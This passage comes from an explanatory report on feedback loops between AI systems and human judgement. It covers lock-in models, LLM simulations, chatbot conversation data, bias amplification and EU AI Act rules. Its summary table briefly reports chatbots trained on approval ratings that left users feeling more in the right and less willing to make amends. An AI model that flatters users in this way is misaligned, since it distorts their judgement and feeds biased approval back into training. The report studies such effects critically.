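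Real AI systems can also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, such as experiments or whether a program runs. In the model, a better-informed AI would make the final belief more accurate but wouldn't change the threshold, so lock-in could still happen. Qiu and colleagues say that independent AI knowledge and human fact-checking work against lock-in, but they don't settle how strong these effects are.

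*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a different model of the same situation, in which runaway confidence does not occur. Each person takes one reading at the start, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of their contacts and an AI. Everyone eventually agrees on a weighted average of the original readings, so an error can come only from giving some people's readings too much weight. Suppose 80 people in one community have an average reading of 10, and 20 people in another have an average of 20. The best estimate is 12, but if the majority mostly listen to one another, everyone might settle on 11.

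An AI can correct this by giving the minority more weight. But its designers rarely know exactly who listens to whom, and the right correction for one society can be too large for another. The paper proves that no range of weights reliably improves on having no AI when the AI updates quickly, but that some ranges do when it updates slowly enough. An AI that updates quickly mostly learns from beliefs it has just influenced. The paper also finds that separate AIs for particular topics or communities reliably help, and that replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic worse.

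### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with opinions. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read the group's beliefs and gave its own, and each simulated person then restated their belief in under ten words. A larger model rated each statement from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end of the scale.

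The beliefs converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. The average belief about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions probably account for some of this. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert on the topic, and that they had to take an "unambiguous stance" and not call the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one of the group's existing beliefs. An authority that picks a single belief can turn a slight majority into a unanimous message, much as the network in the London experiments did with slightly sad faces.

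Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people here. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* had 13 populations of language models recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. Seeing the counts moved the models' choices away from their independent judgements about nine times as far as it had moved people's in an earlier experiment, or four times as far if the songs were also ranked by popularity. People's choices had later drifted back towards the songs they liked independently, but the models' did so less. The ratios are rough because the people listened to songs, whereas the models read lyrics. GPT-4.1 nano wasn't among the 13, but the less capable models generally herded more.

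Nobody in the simulation received new evidence about the topics, either. The simulation can therefore show that opinions converge, but not that they would persist despite contrary evidence, which the definition of lock-in also requires. Qiu and colleagues say they want to add such evidence in future simulations.

### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT's models. Their version had 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They expected lock-in to show up as a narrowing range of ideas in what users wrote.

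They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then sorted these into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters nearer the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. To measure *lineage diversity*, they take two random concepts $u$ and $v$ from users' messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree $T$ has $|T|$ concepts and that cluster has $|T_{uv}|$, the diversity is

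$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}.$$

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if random pairs share only the root, the ratio is always 1 and D is 1. If every pair falls within a cluster of 100, the ratio is 100 and D is 0.5. If users mention only one concept, D is 0.

The formula makes D very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions, and the others are unrelated. Then only 1% of pairs are identical, but each of those pairs has a ratio of 10,000, so the average ratio is about 101 and D falls from 1 to 0.5. A popular template or a single busy user could therefore lower D substantially. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose openings were nearly all copies of one another, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

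The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. The diversity of all concepts together fell with both models.

The second question was whether diversity began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. The main measure turned downwards at all three switches that could be examined. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the third, a GPT-3.5 update.

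They also compared heavy users with themselves before and after the switches, allowing for time, language and other factors. All six estimates pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant (*p* = 0.035 and *p* = 0.030). The main measure gave *p* = 0.07, and another gave 0.98. The agreement in direction is weaker evidence than it would be from six independent estimates, because the measures overlap and come from many of the same conversations.

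Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and concede several weaknesses:

- They don't know why diversity dropped after the switches.
- Some kinds of work may have moved from one model to the other, which would change what people wrote to each.
- Users who found the chatbot less useful may have left.
- GPT-4 data are missing for about four months.
- Their method looks for sudden changes because other influences usually change gradually, but it can still mistake an unrelated event for an effect of the switch.

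Another problem with the switches is that a new version can differ from the old one in many ways. People may ask it different questions because it is better or worse at certain tasks. This shift in questions would begin on the day of the switch, even if the new version had learned nothing from its users' opinions.

The measure also records which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. Messages from two users who ask about abortion can count as similar even if the users hold opposite views. The messages of a thousand users who agree about everything will look diverse if each user asks about a different moral question. D could fall during lock-in, but it could also fall because an election got everyone asking about the same candidate.

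### Do individual users change?

A population's messages can change even if no individual's do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. As a group, users wrote more complex messages and gave the chatbot harder tasks over time. Individual users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, but across the measures, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did. Most of the population's change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones.

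This makes WildChat's overall trends weaker evidence that people's ideas narrowed. Comparing heavy users with themselves avoids the problem, but it gave the weakest results. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has unusually many expert users and many automated requests, so its users may not represent chatbot users in general. But they studied a larger, later edition of WildChat, and much of the automated traffic came after the period Qiu and colleagues covered.

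Stable habits aren't good evidence against lock-in either. Hicke and Tomlinson measured what people used the chatbot for and how they wrote, but people can change their opinions while still asking for summaries and recipes. They also cite research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that WildChat users' opening messages grew more alike over time, with patterns forming within the first three to five conversations. That is a kind of narrowing, but people may just have found a request that worked.

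### Groups that mix people and AI

In the lock-in model, the AI passes people's beliefs back to them. An AI that contributes its own ideas could make a group's ideas more varied. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a short story about a man named John whose cat has been playing with his missing key. In a grid of 25 positions, each participant picked a neighbour's version and elaborated on it. The process ran for 25 rounds with only people, only GPT-4o or a mixture.

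The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but their diversity fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 as they converged on themes such as space and dreams. The diversity of the mixed group's stories rose by 0.098, and they ended up the most varied. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o often dropped them and invented something else. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review that emphasizes this result, reverses these roles, crediting people with the novelty and AI with the continuity.

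The number of participants implies that there was only one grid of each kind, so a few influential stories could have produced some of the difference. The result also doesn't apply to every task. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups tried to guess a target word. On average, 86% of the guesses were different words when people worked alone, compared with 58% in mixed groups and 37% in AI-only groups. Some narrowing was useful in this task, because good guesses get closer to the target.

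*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* argues that the outcome depends on which people and models are in a group, in what proportion, and how they are connected. It also distinguishes the novelty of a single work from the diversity of a population of works. A chatbot can give each of a thousand writers an idea that is new to them and still make their stories more alike.

None of these experiments measured beliefs. Preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks is more relevant, but hard to interpret. Two hostile groups might become less polarised because they have understood each other's evidence, or because both have adopted the AI's answer, which would be a step towards lock-in.

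### Knowledge collapse

A related worry is that chatbots will narrow the range of what people know. Andrew Peterson called this *knowledge collapse* in a paper that first appeared in 2024. The term was back in the news in October 2026, when TechRadar's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026) reported on research about a "vicious cycle" that could cause it worldwide. The University of Copenhagen had publicized the research less than a week earlier in a press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

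In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, phrasing the request for each topic in 200 different ways, and split the answers into 70 million claims. They measured each source's diversity as the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. This number was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model they tested, and 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search, which makes the search results 18.7% more diverse. The press release said GPT-5 gave 18.7% less varied information, but the correct figure for that comparison is about 16%.

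In most of the model families, newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones, which is the opposite of a collapse. Letting models use search results also increased diversity, although Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate those results. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. For topics from five of eight countries, the answers reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia.

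Wright and colleagues measured what models wrote. They didn't measure what people learned from it or what later models learned from people, so their results don't test for a vicious cycle. A higher diversity score also isn't always better, because a false claim that appears in only one answer raises it.

Economists have used the same term for a different process. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which people stop learning because AI gives them good personal advice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. If an AI fixes the bug instead, the programmer benefits just as much, but there is no post for others to learn from. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, learning becomes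 less worthwhile, so people learn less and shared knowledge falls further. People in this model stop gathering evidence, whereas people in the lock-in model keep gathering it but give it too little weight.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the economic model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. It also objects that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their own learning, which nobody has measured. It considers the model's proposed remedy politically unworkable. That remedy would suspend the use of such AI until shared knowledge recovered, then permanently limit its accuracy. Both papers favour better ways of pooling what people know.

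Using several AIs instead of one might also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models and retrained them ten times on their combined output. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten. The advantage remained when the researchers mixed in 10% original text each round. The experiment involved no people, so it is evidence about model collapse and not about human beliefs.

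The lock-in formula gives a similar result for people if trust stays the same. With 100 users, one AI and weights of 0.105, the product is 1.1. If four separate AIs served 25 users each, it would be about 0.28 for each group, well below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about giving every user a personal AI, which they say would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, however, a single user and a personal AI can lock in only if at least one of them gives the other's belief more weight than its own.

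## What the cases share and where they differ

In the lock-in model, beliefs go through the feedback loop many times, but only in equations and simulations. The evidence from real people covers less of the loop.

| Case | What changed in people | Carry-over shown? | Return path | Loop closed? | Outside check | Did judgement improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London experiments | Their own answers moved towards the AI's | Yes | Labels that trained a network | Once round, in the faces task | Right answers, which participants never saw | Worse with a biased AI, better with an accurate one |
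| Simulated diagnosis | They repeated the AI's mistakes | Yes, minutes after the AI was gone | None | No | A visible sample and a stated rule | Worse |
| Children's kidney clinic | One nurse practitioner ordered fewer invasive scans | Reported, without a comparison group | Treatment records used for retraining | Not shown | Later surgery, which depends partly on clinicians | Unclear, without a count of missed obstructions |
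| Go | Professionals played better moves | Yes, in tournaments | Almost none, since engines learn from self-play | No | Wins and losses | Yes |
| Writing | Opinions and vocabulary shifted | Yes, mostly within minutes | Published text | Not shown | None for most opinions | No agreed measure |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters rejected both answers more often | Not directly, since nobody recorded which AI they had used | Votes | Not shown | None | Unclear |
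| Chatbots trained on approval | Users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | Not tested on later ratings | Clicks and ratings | Not shown | Seldom any for personal advice | Worse in the imagined disputes |
| Knapsack | People packed better with good models | Not tested | Decisions used as labels | Inferred | The best solution, which a computer can find | Yes with good models, perhaps worse with the weakest |
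| Lock-in model | Simulated users stopped learning from new evidence | Assumed | Beliefs that the AI pools | Yes, in theory | Private readings, which lose their influence | Worse at learning, though often close to the truth |

The simulated diagnosis task provides the best evidence of carry-over, but nobody trained another system on the participants' answers. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks is the clearest case of human judgement feeding back into a model, though it hasn't been shown that ChatGPT had already changed what its users liked. To combine the two cases into one complete loop, we would have to assume that people learn from a chatbot's conversation the way they learn from labels on tissue samples.

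The table also shows that an outside check doesn't guarantee better judgement. Participants in the diagnosis task got worse even though they had the sample in front of them and knew the rule. In the moving-dots task, participants improved when they worked with the accurate algorithm, although nobody told them which one it was. In both tasks, the effect depended on whether the AI was right. An outside check helps mainly by making the AI accurate, as game results did for Go engines, and by exposing its mistakes to people who look for them.

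### Learning from an AI and judging an AI

Exposure to AI output made some people adopt a system's errors and made others harder to please, most likely because their tasks differed. In the faces and diagnosis tasks, the AI's answers gave people information about what they were judging. Arena's voters were judging the answers themselves, so they compared new answers with the good ones they had seen before.

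People who adopt an AI system's error stop objecting to it, so the developer hears less about it. People who become harder to please object more, which gives the developer a reason to improve the system, at least in ways users can notice.

Both changes can happen in the same person. The eye doctor who rejects a colleague's two-paragraph reply has become harder to please, but only because the doctor has adopted the AI's idea of how long a reply should be. Researchers could check Arena's records to see whether "both are bad" votes rose faster for short answers than for long ones of similar quality. A faster rise for short answers would suggest that voters had picked up a preference for length, while an equal rise would suggest a generally higher threshold.

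### How fast could a bias grow?

A simple rule describes one turn of the loop:

$$\text{bias after one turn} = \text{starting bias}\times\text{amplification}\times\text{uptake}.$$

Amplification is the system's bias divided by the bias in its training labels. Uptake is the share of the system's bias that people then show in their own judgements. The faces task is the only experiment here that measures bias in the labels, the system and people's later judgements for the same kind of judgement. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceed 50%. The last row applies the rule to the version in which people took the network's place.

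| | Starting bias | Amplification | Bias passed on | Uptake | Bias after one turn | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, average over all blocks | 3.08 | × 5.0 | 15.33 | × 0.41 | 6.3 | × 2.0 |
| Network, last block | 3.08 | × 5.0 | 15.33 | × 0.75 | 11.44 | × 3.7 |
| People instead of a network | 3.08 | × 1.6 | 4.8 | × 0.30 | 1.45 | × 0.5 |

A bias grows if amplification times uptake is more than 1. The network's amplification is 5, so the loop enlarges the bias if people take up more than a fifth of the network's bias. When people passed the bias to one another, it shrank by about half, though the numbers in that row are so small that chance could account for much of them.

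Uptake was far lower in the moving-dots task. People absorbed about 11% of the biased algorithm's error into their estimates, or 8% after subtracting the slight bias they had shown when working alone. In the follow-up, where people worked only with the biased algorithm, uptake was about 20%. The figures were similar in the simulated diagnosis task, where the AI mislabelled every critical sample and using it raised people's later error rate by 13 to 26 percentage points.

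If the faces network's amplification of 5 had applied to the dots, the bias would have halved in one turn at an uptake of 11% and stayed level at 20%. This is only an illustration, because nobody trained the dots algorithms on human answers, and a lean in yes-or-no answers isn't the same quantity as an error on a scale. But it shows that a fairly small difference in how much people absorb can determine whether a loop makes a bias grow or fade. Uptake probably also varies with age. Glickman and Sharot worry particularly about children, whose knowledge is more malleable.

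The growth factor shouldn't be applied repeatedly, because amplification has to fall as the bias approaches its maximum of 50 points, when every answer is "more sad". At a constant 3.7 a turn, the bias would go from 3.08 points to 11.4, then 42.5, then 158. Even at 2.0 a turn, it would pass the maximum on the fourth turn. The experiment doesn't show how soon amplification would start to fall.

Amplification also depends on how noisy the labels are, and ranged from 1 with nearly clean labels to almost 17 with random ones. People who had learned from the network might answer more consistently than the first group, which would reduce amplification on the next turn, or less consistently, which would increase it. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network, so it is unknown which would happen.

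The rule also leaves out bias that enters from elsewhere. It predicts that people who start with no bias will have none after one turn, but the people in the dots task started with almost none and acquired some because the researchers had built bias into the algorithm. A company could do the same by accident if it trained a system on unrepresentative data.

### Which remedy acts on which step

People have proposed remedies for different parts of the loop, so a remedy that works well at one step can leave another untouched.

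| Remedy | What it acts on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Uptake | They helped somewhat when people could check the AI's labels, but not in the writing experiments |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Following bad advice on the case at hand | People can still drift from case to case |
| Blinded assessors | Return path: nobody copies the AI's answer into the label | Assessors who have used the AI may already share its errors |
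| Frozen references, such as unchanged models or saved answers | Return path: they show how far ratings have drifted | They don't show which standard was better |
| Delayed ratings | Return path: users may have discovered a mistake | Some mistakes never come to light |
| Outcome data, such as tissue results | Starting bias, amplification and the return path | They can be slow or costly, and treatment can distort them |

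The growth rule helps to compare warnings with accurate labels. In the most successful experiment on warnings, warned participants repeated about half as many of the AI's errors as unwarned participants did. Halving uptake in the faces task would cut growth in the last block from 3.7 to 1.9, so the bias would still almost double. Accurate labels could do more, because with amplification at 1, the bias can't grow unless people exaggerate what the AI shows them, however much they trust it.

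Labels from people who have never used the system would also help. Suppose one label in five comes from people who have learned the network's bias, and the rest come from newcomers with the original 3.08 points. After one turn, the labels' combined bias would be 4.75 points instead of 11.44. If nothing else changed, it would level off at about 9.6 points instead of growing without limit. At a growth factor of 3.7, the bias would grow without limit only if exposed people supplied more than about 27% of the labels. The real threshold would be different because the growth factor wouldn't stay constant, but even a minority of exposed annotators could be enough to cause unlimited growth. Developers would therefore benefit from recording which annotators had used the system before.

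Explanations are another popular remedy, meant to help people spot bad advice by showing the reasoning behind it, but the evidence that they work is weak. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They also cite experiments in which people relied less on an AI after seeing it fail at the start. Their own 2023 experiments kept the AI's errors out of the opening trials, so people might have absorbed less if the errors had come first. But an early failure can also put people off a system that is usually right.

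### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer takes little effort, and recent evidence suggests that it makes them defer to the AI less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language.

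The explanations affected members of the public most. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing reason. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

People also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Even physicians did this, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. Columbia DBMI gives no figure for the effect. Deferring more isn't always a mistake, because if an AI diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a doctor 80%, a doctor who always defers will do better than one who often overrules it. Forming their own judgement first is most useful to people who can tell good advice from bad once they notice a disagreement.

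Judging before seeing the AI's answer works by creating disagreement. A doctor who has already written "harmless" and then sees the AI's "suspicious" has a reason to look again, whereas one who sees "suspicious" first may never form a separate opinion. But this protection lasts only while the doctor's first opinion stays independent of the AI. In the faces task, the dots task and the study of British GPs, people judged first, and their first answers still drifted towards the AI's.

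Suppose an AI misses 10 tumours in every 100 scans that contain one. A new radiologist, who judges each scan before seeing the AI's answer, spots 8 of those 10 and looks again when the AI disagrees. After a year of seeing the AI's answers, the same radiologist spots only 3 of every 10 that the AI misses, even though the hospital's procedure hasn't changed. A reviewer would see from the records that the radiologist and the AI agreed more often, and might take this as a sign that both were doing well.

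Judging first could even speed up the drift. A person who guesses, sees an answer and adjusts follows the same steps as a trainee who learns from corrections. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could have one group judge first and another see the AI's answer first over several hundred cases, then give both groups new cases without the AI. If the group that judged first repeated more of the AI's errors on the new cases, hospitals would have to weigh that harm against the mistakes that judging first prevents while people are using the AI.

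Working alone for a longer period before using AI may protect some skills. The think tank CFG's report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites research in which people who wrote essays alone before getting access to AI remembered more and wrote better essays with it than those who relied on AI from the start. That result concerns skill, though, and in the simulated diagnosis task, practising alone on 40 samples didn't stop people from following the AI's errors.

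Judging first may not prevent drift, but it creates a record that makes drift visible. A hospital that saves each doctor's first answers can compare them from year to year on similar cases, or on a few old scans with known results. With only final decisions, the hospital can't tell carry-over from simple compliance.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Most of the detailed duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to *high-risk* systems, which include hiring tools, university admissions tools and AI in medical devices. Two of the Act's provisions directly address parts of the feedback loop.

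The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rule on feedback loops, which covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must do what they can to stop a system's biased output from shaping the data it later takes in, and take measures against any loops that remain. The Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule on human oversight. Companies must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

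Neither provision applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need and had published only one, on quality management. So developers have little official guidance on what would count as dealing with a feedback loop.

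Suppose a company sells a hospital a diagnostic model in 2029 and never updates it. Over five years, the doctors come to miss the same kind of tumour that the model misses. The rule on feedback loops doesn't cover this, because the model has learned nothing since its release. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that companies may still have to address feedback loops involving a frozen model. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to stay accurate throughout their lifecycle, and a frozen model can become less accurate as its output changes the conditions in which it is used.

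That argument works if the model changes which patients the hospital sees, since its accuracy could then fall. It works much less well if the model changes how the doctors diagnose. The model would be exactly as accurate in 2034 as in 2029 when measured against tissue results, but it would seem to have improved when measured against the doctors' own diagnoses. The company could meet its duty on accuracy while the doctors using its product became worse at their jobs.

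If the company later trained a new model on those doctors' diagnoses, it would have to meet the Act's rules on training data. Article 10, which comes closest to covering the whole loop, requires developers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. To comply, though, the company would need to discover that the doctors' diagnoses had changed, and it couldn't do that by comparing them with the old model's answers.

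Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system indefinitely without the rules applying to it, even though carry-over doesn't depend on the system changing.

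The rule on automation bias covers frozen models, but it concerns people who rely on an AI's output. A doctor who has absorbed the model's errors can make them without looking at the output, even if the doctor knows about automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people who have used the same system for years may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

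Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see problems even with the rule's narrower aim. The rule puts the duty on the company that makes the system, but automation bias arises in the organisation that uses it and can depend on workload or motivation. The rule is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI usually requires knowing the right answer. They recommend that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also quote an earlier European Parliament opinion warning that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, which is closer to carry-over than anything in the final rule on oversight.

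These rules don't cover most of the chatbots in the other cases, because an assistant that helps with essays or quarrels isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act's duty on AI literacy is broader and has applied since February 2025, but it concerns the staff of companies that make or use AI, not the public. The Omnibus also weakened this duty, so companies now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that they know enough.

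CFG argues more generally that rules that test each system against a fixed threshold miss harm that builds up over many interactions. Its examples are mostly about mental health, but the same gap exists for professional judgement. The Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. The guidance could recommend that users regularly judge some cases with known answers while the AI is switched off, which would show whether their judgement had changed even if the model hadn't.
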